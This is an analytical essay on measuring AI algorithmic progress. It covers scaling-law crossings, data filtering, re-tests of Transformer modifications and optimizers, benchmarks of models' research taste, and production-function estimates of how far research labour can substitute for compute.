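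In practice, two runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. Suppose that, by chance, the loss is 0.02 too low in B's smallest run and 0.02 too high in its largest. Each error is less than 1% of the loss, but the curves fitted by the same method now cross beyond 10^30 FLOP, and the team rejects B.

Limited tuning can distort the estimate in the same way. The company's engineers have spent years finding good settings for A. For B, the team finds good settings at 10^18 FLOP and copies them to the larger models, where they fit less well as model size grows. If this adds 0.007, 0.013 and 0.020 to the losses of the three larger models, the estimated crossing moves to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just beyond the main run. Repeating the runs would average out the chance errors but not this one, because every repetition would use the same poor settings.

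The team could run a larger test. Training both methods at 10^22 FLOP would take about nine times as much compute as all eight earlier runs combined, and B would lead by only 0.006, which is easily within the noise. At 10^23 FLOP, the lead would grow to 0.015. That test uses 1% of the main run's compute for each method, so a company can run it for a few of the most promising methods, but testing a hundred would take as much compute as the main run.

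### Data filtering

Mohri and colleagues found a real example of such a crossing. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it as low quality. There is good evidence that this filtering helps when compute is limited. Mohri and colleagues asked whether it still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the archive and made five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample for different lengths of time, often making many passes over the same text. The unfiltered sample went from being the worst choice at the lowest compute to the best at the highest. With 15 million parameters, it looked as though it would never overtake four of the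 five filtered versions, but with 330 million or more, it overtook all five after enough training.

A filter leaves less text, so a large model has to start rereading sooner, and it learns less from each rereading. Large models also seem to tolerate bad text well. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when its training data included added documents with their words in random order. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The authors suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, whereas a small model doesn't have room to do this.

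To predict when unfiltered text would beat filtered text for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers used the usual method of fitting a curve and extending it. They drew samples of up to 10 billion tokens and compared each with a single filtered version. For every model size, they recorded how much training the unfiltered text needed before it gave better results. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. They then fitted two scaling laws, one with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters and one with a fixed number of passes. Under both, unfiltered text overtakes filtered text near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs.

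So filtering is still the right choice for now, as the paper accepts. The date when the lines cross is much less certain than the fact that they do. Both lines fit the measured points almost perfectly, but the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, so a small error in slope would change the date a lot. The experiments also didn't include mixture-of-experts models or post-training. They do show that the best filter depends on both the compute and the amount of text available, so a developer who tested filters only on small models with plenty of fresh text would have no reason to suspect that the ranking could change.

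### The cost of inventing, proving and using an idea

Josephson argues that the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only with a lot of compute. He and his team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, traced innovations through successive generations of well-documented language models. They called an innovation *compute-independent* if its benefit appears in small models and persists or grows in larger ones, and *compute-dependent* if it does little in small models, or even makes them worse, and helps only with large amounts of compute.

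The team then tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5x. For compute-dependent innovations, Josephson cites gains of 10x to 50x or more from the literature, and he thinks these innovations may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

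The evidence for this is fairly weak. Josephson's team ran its tests at only one size, so the classification depends heavily on the literature. Josephson says nearly all the compute-dependent advances were the Transformer and its derivatives. But the Transformer already beat the LSTM several times over in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so by Josephson's definition it should count as compute-independent, even though its gain grows with compute. Multi-query attention is a better example of a compute-dependent advance. It saves memory, which hardly mattered in the small models of 2019, and Josephson's team measured no gain from it in training. It became important once models grew large enough for memory to be a problem.

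Barnett measured how much compute researchers used on 36 pretraining innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for every model trained in that paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

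About half the innovations would have been possible if no project had used more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100 chips per project would also have allowed about half. The compute used for the other 27 innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Researchers with larger clusters may run larger experiments just because they can, so this growth doesn't prove that ideas are getting harder to find with little compute. Barnett counts only what the original papers reported, which leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale.

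Barnett's figures therefore mostly cover the cost of inventing an idea, which can be very different from the cost of proving it. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in eleven hours at its full rated speed. At the other extreme is fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a missing passage using the text on both sides. The paper that introduced it used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek later used a third more than that to test the method again for its own models. (How well published methods survive such re-tests is a question for the next section.)

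Benefiting from an idea can take far more compute than thinking of it or demonstrating it. Anyone can think of not filtering the data, and Mohri and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in models with at most a few billion parameters. But if their extrapolation is right, not filtering the full archive won't help until a training run reaches about 10^30 FLOP. Other ideas need many chips at once but little total compute. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but the researchers needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s to test it.

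This helps explain why Barnett and Josephson disagree about restrictions on chips. Barnett thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries have enough hardware to invent new methods. Josephson thinks controls will slow progress by making the largest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm. Both could be partly right, because a country with few chips might invent nearly as many methods but be less sure which ones to trust and gain less from using them.

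### Predicting results before the experiment

Researchers could save a lot of compute if they could tell in advance which ideas would fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well people and language models can predict which of two ideas will work better. Each question described two methods compared in the same published paper, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards, and the task was to pick the one that did better on more of the benchmarks. The dataset had 6,000 such pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have seen the result in training.

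Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did about as well as a coin toss. After further training on the 6,000 known outcomes, and with a tool that searched older papers, it got 77% right. Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 pairs about language models, with five researchers judging each pair. The majority judged 22 pairs correctly (48.9%), and the trained system judged 29 correctly (64.4%).

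That is a difference of only seven pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, surely less than they would spend choosing a project of their own. The system also judged 33 unpublished ideas against existing methods and got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had similar success with a much smaller model. They trained it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it correctly predicted 77.1% of the results in their test set. GPT-5, without this training, predicted 61.1%. Past results evidently contain patterns that a model can learn. But these tests use results that researchers had already published, and they don't measure whether the winning idea would still win with thousands of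 times more compute.

Expert reviewers can badly misjudge ideas that nobody has tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those other reviewers had given the written proposals.

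| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored well above the human ideas but ended slightly below them. The AI ideas' larger drop in scores is statistically significant, but the final gap is not when each project counts once, so the study doesn't establish that human ideas were better. It does show that proposals can appeal to experts for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. The correlations between scores before and after the projects were carried out were mostly weak. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

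These results also complicate tests that score a model on whether it agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a model, and at first they agreed on only 53% of pairs. Estimated agreement rose to 77% after the researchers discussed their disagreements and the team kept only pairs with confident judgments and a clear difference in score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the experts on 60% of the remaining 92 pairs, more than any other model tested. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' choices with directions that human authors proposed, without assuming that those authors were right.

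### Tests of research taste that run the experiments

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six current models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three AI judges, two of which were also among the six models under test, rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices were the best of the five more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. The models could produce worthwhile experiments, but there was little evidence that they could pick which to run first. Because AI judges decided which experiments were valuable, the study shares some of the weakness of the expert reviews.

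*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by how much compute it saves. It has eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or training a small language model, each with a numerical score. The model or person being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes and runs the code. If the best human attempt reaches a score after 20 hours of chip time and a model reaches the same score after 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

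They recruited 24 human experts, gave every attempt up to 40 hours on one H100, and tested 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their lead over the experts' final results isn't growing nearly as fast.

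Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the invented example above, failing to repeat experiments could lead a team to reject method B.

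The tasks also made progress unusually easy to see. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to devise its own measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Even at its full rated speed, an H100 performs only about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 40 hours, and the largest training runs use over three million times as much. TasteVal is good evidence that models can now search efficiently at a small scale, but it can't show whether they can tell which ideas that work at that scale will also work at a large one.

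### How taste and compute depend on each other

A team with better research taste needs less compute because it wastes fewer experiments. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and quotes a similar one from *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* forecasters expected hardware limits and waiting times to cause sharply diminishing returns unless AI systems became better at choosing experiments.

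Suppose one idea in 20 works. A team that tests ideas in random order will need 20 tests, on average, to find a good one. Now suppose the team has a model that correctly classifies 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones, and tests only the ideas it predicts will work. About 15% of these will work, so the team will need fewer than seven tests per success on average, about a third as many as before. But it will also discard 23% of the good ideas. This may be acceptable if the discarded ideas are ordinary, but not if they include the next Transformer, or methods like B that do worse in every small test.

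Researchers can also skip an experiment if they can predict its result well enough. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. The crudest method is to guess that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the crudest method's accuracy and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about 2030, although this forecast again concerns experiments on one chip.

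The opposing argument is that good taste comes from expensive experiments. The model that Wen and colleagues used did no better than chance until they trained it on thousands of results, which had taken other people labour and compute to produce. Such results need to be produced only once, and then every copy of an AI system can learn from them. But published results come mostly from small experiments. A company needs to know which ideas kept working as compute grew, and the evidence comes from series of larger runs that few organisations can afford and that companies often keep private. An AI system trained only on small experiments might learn to prefer method A.

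On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn point out that developers may not yet be training models specifically for this kind of taste. The improvement they measured could come from models becoming more capable in general, in which case models don't need a large collection of past results for every new problem. Nobody has shown that the improvement extends to predicting results at much larger scales.

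More compute may also reduce the need for taste. Forethought argues that if an idea's gain grows with compute, a larger experiment makes the idea easier to recognise. A new method has to beat a baseline that people have spent years tuning, and the first version of the method is usually poor. If that version achieves only a tenth of the possible gain, a method that should have given 5x gives 0.5x and looks worse than the baseline, while one that should have given 1,000x still gives 100x and is obviously better. Forethought gives the example that if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a terrible version would now beat an LSTM by an enormous margin.

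This argument is persuasive for ideas like the Transformer, but it doesn't apply to ideas whose gain stays constant with scale, and the gain from data filtering is harder to see in a larger experiment. Larger experiments also leave less compute for other ideas. With 10^23 FLOP, a team could try a hundred ideas at 10^21 FLOP each, ten at 10^22 or one at 10^23. A team with poor taste doesn't have enough compute both to try the many ideas it needs to and to run the large experiments it needs to recognise the good ones.

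## Why is it hard to say, even in hindsight, which advances mattered?

Before a main training run, a team has to guess which methods will work. Even afterwards, it can be hard to say which advances mattered, because "this advance mattered" can mean four different things: that developers adopted it, that it caused a large gain, that the field would have missed the gain without it, or that it introduced an important idea. How much the Transformer mattered, for example, depends heavily on which meaning is used.

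| Question | Evidence needed | Answer for the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers adopt it? | Descriptions of finished models | Yes, almost all of them, with small changes |
| How much gain did it cause? | Old and new methods trained under matched conditions | 7x by one estimate, 352x by another |
| What would the field have missed without it? | A history in which nobody invented it | Unknown, possibly just a delay |
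| Who had the idea first? | Earlier papers | Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks |

Adoption of a technique is easy to observe, but it's weak evidence that the technique improves models. A developer who copies a successful model will also copy the parts that do nothing, because testing each part takes compute.

It is even harder to know what the field would have lost without a given advance. The experiments in the original Transformer paper would take a single modern chip about half a day, so other teams could have run them. If one of those teams had found a similar design a year later, the field would have lost a year's use of it, not the whole 352x. The Chinchilla correction may have been even easier to replace. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that it came late partly because finding the mistake took many expensive runs, and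 partly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge. DeepMind found it fairly soon after that, and someone else probably would have if DeepMind hadn't.

The person who has an idea may also lack the compute to benefit from it. Epoch AI gives the examples of training models to reason and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers could have thought of both while models were still small, but using either on a model like GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time.

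### Re-tests of changes to the Transformer

Researchers can at least test how much a method helps by training models with and without it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, did this for more than 40 Transformer variants. They rebuilt each variant in the same codebase, using a model with 223 million parameters as the baseline, and trained it on about 34 billion tokens. They kept the training settings the same for nearly all variants and held either parameter count or computation roughly equal. They then compared the models on three language tasks and, separately, on English-to-German translation.

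Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, or they added parameters or slowed training. Several others that helped came from the codebase the team was using, so a method's benefit may depend on details of the code that its paper doesn't mention. Some of the team had also invented methods in this last group, and may have known better than others how to make them work.

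The new methods might have done better with settings tuned for each of them. The team checked this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Only two of 25 new configurations beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer had reached 2.182 after the same amount of training. One example can't rule out poor tuning as the explanation for the other methods, but if it were the main problem, one would expect more of them to have done well with the shared settings by chance.

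Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. They trained 19 modified Transformers and a baseline, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes appeared to help and six appeared to hurt. But with 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one change will look significant even if none has any effect. After correcting for this, they had two improvements left, worth 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. When they tried the weaker of the two in a model with 3 billion parameters, training broke down on all three attempts.

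The paper concludes that most modifications don't transfer, but its larger runs suggest a milder conclusion. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, most of them by too little to pass the strict test, also did so at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so either an unlucky baseline or small real gains could explain all seven results. The method that ranked first at the smaller size fell to sixth at the larger one. The study is better at identifying harmful changes than at ranking useful ones.

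Even some of the failures are hard to interpret. One method, HyperConnections, did badly, but Zhao and colleagues had left out part of the original design because their shared code couldn't support it. Another, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points, so someone who looked only at the loss would have missed most of the decline in performance.

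### Claims of faster optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that decides how each training step changes a model's parameters. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although many researchers claim to have found a better one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed they train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, with most claiming twice the speed.

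To check such claims, they compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately by changing one setting at a time, keeping the change if it clearly lowered the loss, and repeating until no change helped. This took too many runs at the largest size, so they predicted the best settings there from the results on smaller models. They then calculated how many more tokens AdamW needed to match each optimizer's final loss.

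Many earlier papers had used a baseline recipe taken from GPT-3. In a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved benchmark scores. Two optimizers could also swap places late in training, so comparing them halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

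Other careful tests gave different results. Much of the disagreement concerns Muon, which adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW adjusts every number separately. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspect that the difference was largely due to hardware. Semenov's team mostly used one to eight chips, which suit small batches of text, and the two winning optimizers do well with small batches. Wen and Hall's team had more hardware and used larger batches, which favour Muon.

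Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the shrinking advantage may come from poor tuning. When they adjusted the settings for each model size by a rule derived from theory, Muon was about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the advantage soon vanished as the models grew. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one. Qiu and colleagues also calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so estimates of an optimizer's advantage are very sensitive to small differences in loss.

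Results from larger models are better for Muon. Wen and Hall's team had extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon consistently outperformed it in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, also adopted a version of Muon. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites this adoption and an earlier measurement of a twofold gain as evidence for Muon at pretraining scale. Muon has clearly been adopted, but estimates of its gain still range from almost nothing to twofold.

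Which method looks better also depends on the measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons that used equal amounts of data. But AdamW did better when language models were compared by training time, because Muon's extra calculations took more than half of the time. These models were small and used a basic version of Muon, so the time penalty may be much smaller in a large, well-engineered run.

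Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Models pretrained with AdamW overtook those pretrained with Muon once there was enough pretraining data, and larger models needed less data per parameter for this to happen. A company could therefore choose Muon because it reduces pretraining loss and get a slightly worse product.

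### Changes that depend on each other

Real models usually differ from their predecessors in many ways at once. Suppose a model with an old architecture and old data needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance. A new architecture alone reduces this to 50, and new data alone also reduces it to 50, but together they reduce it to 10. If we count the architecture first, it gets credit for 2x and the data for 5x. If we count the data first, those numbers swap. (Gundlach's team found the opposite interaction, with several changes giving less together than their separate gains implied.)

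One way around the problem is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order. In this example, the architecture and the data would each get about 3.2x. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values to divide credit for progress in image classification between broad categories rather than individual inventions. It found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as more compute.

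Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they don't measure the effect of removing a single change. In the example, training without the new data would take five times as much compute, not the 3.2 times given by its Shapley value. Calculating the values by experiment also requires training a model with every combination of changes, which would take 4,096 training runs for a dozen changes.

Outsiders often don't even know what the changes were. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly discover improvements, many worth about 1.2x, some about 2x and occasionally one worth about 10x. Outsiders can't check these numbers if the companies don't publish the methods, baselines and test model sizes. Companies also keep failures to themselves. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but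 not at large scale. The public record mostly contains methods that academics could afford to test and companies were willing to share.

### Better data or better algorithms

Data may be responsible for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their architectures don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

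Epoch's evidence for the role of data comes mostly from Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they process their text heavily and use other models to generate some of it, targeting the tasks they care about. One data supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Millidge thinks very few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive impact. His main examples of those that did are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the intermediate training that comes before it, and both depend heavily on good datasets.

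DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the language model BERT (a technique called distillation), kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% as much training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it ignores the compute used to train BERT.

The spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute the data saves, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch also mentions studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Its researchers once split their estimate of progress into gains from using data better and gains from using parameters better. Most of the progress seemed to come from data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

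A better test would combine old and new training recipes with old and new datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does this, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2 and datasets ranging from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). The result appears to favour data, but the essay calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. One complication is that the newer dataset is much larger as well as cleaner. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so training a large model on it would soon require repeating data.

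The cost of matching GPT-2 shows why such experiments are necessary. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests, as a plausible guess, that cheaper hardware might account for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, hardware-specific optimizations for 2.5x and better data for 8x. These multiply to 600, but they would also do so if algorithms accounted for 20x and data for 2x, in which case algorithms would have mattered far more than data.

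The categories also overlap. If a company invents a way to generate better practice problems, it has improved its data by improving an algorithm, and it may need a lot of compute to generate and check the problems. Epoch is probably right that data explains a large share of software progress, particularly on benchmarks, but we can't infer from this whether further progress will depend more on labour or on compute.

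### Several explanations for DeepSeek-V3

Although DeepSeek-V3 is unusually well documented, it is still hard to say why it was so efficient. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, about one-eleventh of the 31 million that the largest Llama 3.1 model took on the more powerful H100.

Josephson credits three algorithmic improvements in V3: a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and mixed-precision training, which speeds up some calculations by using less exact numbers. But he treats data as fixed, which he lists as a limitation. If DeepSeek had better training text than Meta, that accounts for some of the elevenfold difference.

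Some of it may also come from other companies' models. Epoch suggests that distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. But Epoch doesn't think distillation fully explains how Chinese companies catch up. If V3 learned from text written by stronger models, its chip-hours leave out the compute used to train those models. The chip-hours also leave out DeepSeek's own experiments, such as its tests of fill-in-the-middle training.

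The result also depends on the unit of measurement and the model V3 is compared with. Lower-precision numbers let a chip do more operations per hour, which reduces chip-hours but not FLOP. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so part of V3's advantage is the general advantage of mixture-of-experts models. Even that advantage is hard to estimate. Byrnes raised his estimate from 2x to 3x after a reader told him about refinements in V3 that he had overlooked. Josephson adds that V3's most important innovations work best at large scale, so a company with much less compute might have gained little from them.

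These explanations have different consequences. If DeepSeek's researchers found many new algorithms, more researchers might find more. If the advantage came mainly from switching to mixture-of-experts, other companies can make the same switch, but only once. If V3 learned from stronger models, the method can help a follower catch up but won't necessarily help a leader advance. We can't tell from a single ratio of chip-hours how much each explanation contributed.

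### Counting breakthroughs and learning from them

Counting past breakthroughs can badly mislead forecasters, who sometimes work out how many there were per year and assume that the rate will continue, or that more researchers will raise it. A list drawn from the optimizer papers would contain ten breakthroughs, eight of them with a reported gain of 2x. But a model normally uses one optimizer, so most of these gains can't be combined, and the largest gain measured in the re-test was 1.4x. A count also gives the Transformer the same weight as a new activation function, and leaves out how many failed ideas and how much compute each success required.

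Counting only widely adopted methods would remove many false claims, but it would still include harmless habits that developers copied from one another. If only methods with a measured gain counted, the answer would depend on the size of the models used to test them. To estimate what extra researchers would add, a forecaster needs to know which discoveries would otherwise have come much later, and there is less evidence on this than on the other questions.

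Errors in published results also matter for AI systems that do research. Some developers train models on published comparisons to predict which ideas will work. Suppose a fifth of those comparisons favor the wrong method because the baseline was poorly tuned. A model that always picked the better method would score 80% on a test made from the same papers. A model that had learned that new methods usually beat old ones in published papers could score higher, but it would be worse at choosing methods for a real training run.

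New experiments can correct some of these errors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to training recipes. It uses a library of 40 reviewed mechanisms, each with a hypothesis and supporting evidence, and 300 records of proposals and their measured outcomes. If a mechanism looked good because it was compared with a weak baseline, the outcomes may show it. But people selected the mechanisms, and the proposals must keep the model size, data and training budget fixed. The system can learn which accepted ideas help in those conditions, but not whether the library leaves out a good idea or whether the ideas would rank differently with a thousand times more compute.

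### Forecasting the total without dividing it up

Forecasters may not need to know which ideas mattered. Economists can forecast a country's growth without crediting each invention, and we can measure how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls without explaining why. Epoch AI is somewhat reassured that different methods all give estimates of software progress of several times a year. It also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests progress of 2x to 5x a year.

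The reply is good if the future resembles the past. With many small improvements, errors about individual ideas tend to cancel out, and a false breakthrough doesn't distort a trend based on finished models. But an aggregate trend can still be wrong. One of Epoch's estimates assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that because they don't, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

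Even an accurate trend isn't enough to predict what will happen if its causes change. As long as research staff, compute and data all keep growing as before, a forecaster who credits the researchers and one who credits compute will make the same prediction, and both may be right. If AI systems then multiply the research labour while compute stays fixed, the first will expect progress to accelerate and the second will expect it to almost stop. The past trend fits both forecasts equally well. To choose between them, we need to know how much progress came from labour and how much from compute, but not who deserves credit for each idea.

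## How far can more research labour make up for limited compute?

Researchers usually separate the effects of labour and compute with a formula that economists developed for factories. The formula calculates output from two inputs, and a single number in it determines how easily one input can replace the other.

### The production function

Economists call the formula a constant-elasticity production function:

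Y = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p)

Here L is research labour, K is experimental compute and Y is the pace of software progress. Each is measured relative to its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is labour's importance at today's mix of labour and compute. If a is 0.5, 1% more labour raises Y by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more compute. p determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other as the mix changes. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − p), instead of p.

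If p is above 0, which means an elasticity above 1, labour and compute are *substitutes*. Careful thought can replace experiments, and a company with a fixed cluster can keep speeding up its research by adding researchers. If p is below 0, they are *complements*. Extra researchers help at first, but more and more of them end up waiting for the same chips, and progress approaches a limit that adding labour can't raise.

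At p = 0, the formula becomes Y = L^a · K^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Output then has no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by the same amount. As p goes to minus infinity, labour and compute become perfect complements, and output equals whichever of L and K is smaller.

The sparse-attention project, in which faster labour could not shorten the 40 days of waiting, is a case of this formula with p = −1. If labour becomes s times as fast and waiting took a share w of the original time, the speed-up is 1/((1 − w)/s + w), which is the production function with L = s, K = 1 and a = 1 − w. The project's speed-up could not exceed 2.5x because the team ran the same experiments however much labour it had. A team that could use extra labour to need less compute would have a higher p.

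### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Suppose a = 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labour rises to 10. If p = −0.5, we first take 10^(−0.5), which is 0.316. Averaging this with 1 gives 0.658, and raising 0.658 to the power of −2 gives 2.31. So ten times the labour makes progress 2.3 times as fast. Other values of p give:

| p | Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
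| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Mild complementarity between labour and compute matters little when the increase in labour is small. With ten times the labour, p = 0 and p = −0.2 give similar results, but with 100,000 times the labour, the gain is 316x at p = 0 and 20x at p = −0.2.

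The example assumes that labour needs no chips, which isn't true of AI researchers. If they took half the chips used for experiments, ten times the labour would give 2.2x at p = 0 and only 1.3x at p = −0.5. Companies are already making this trade. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this report but found almost no data on how large such shares are.

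### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to work out the elasticity from what AI companies buy. A company that wants to minimise its costs will buy labour and compute until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to output. Applied to the production function, this gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

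where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. At σ = 1, the company will use ten times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute per dollar of wages doesn't change. At σ = 2, it will use a hundred times as much and spend ten times more. At σ = 0.5, it will use only about three times as much and spend less. So if chips get cheaper and companies devote a larger share of their budgets to them, the formula implies that compute and labour are substitutes.

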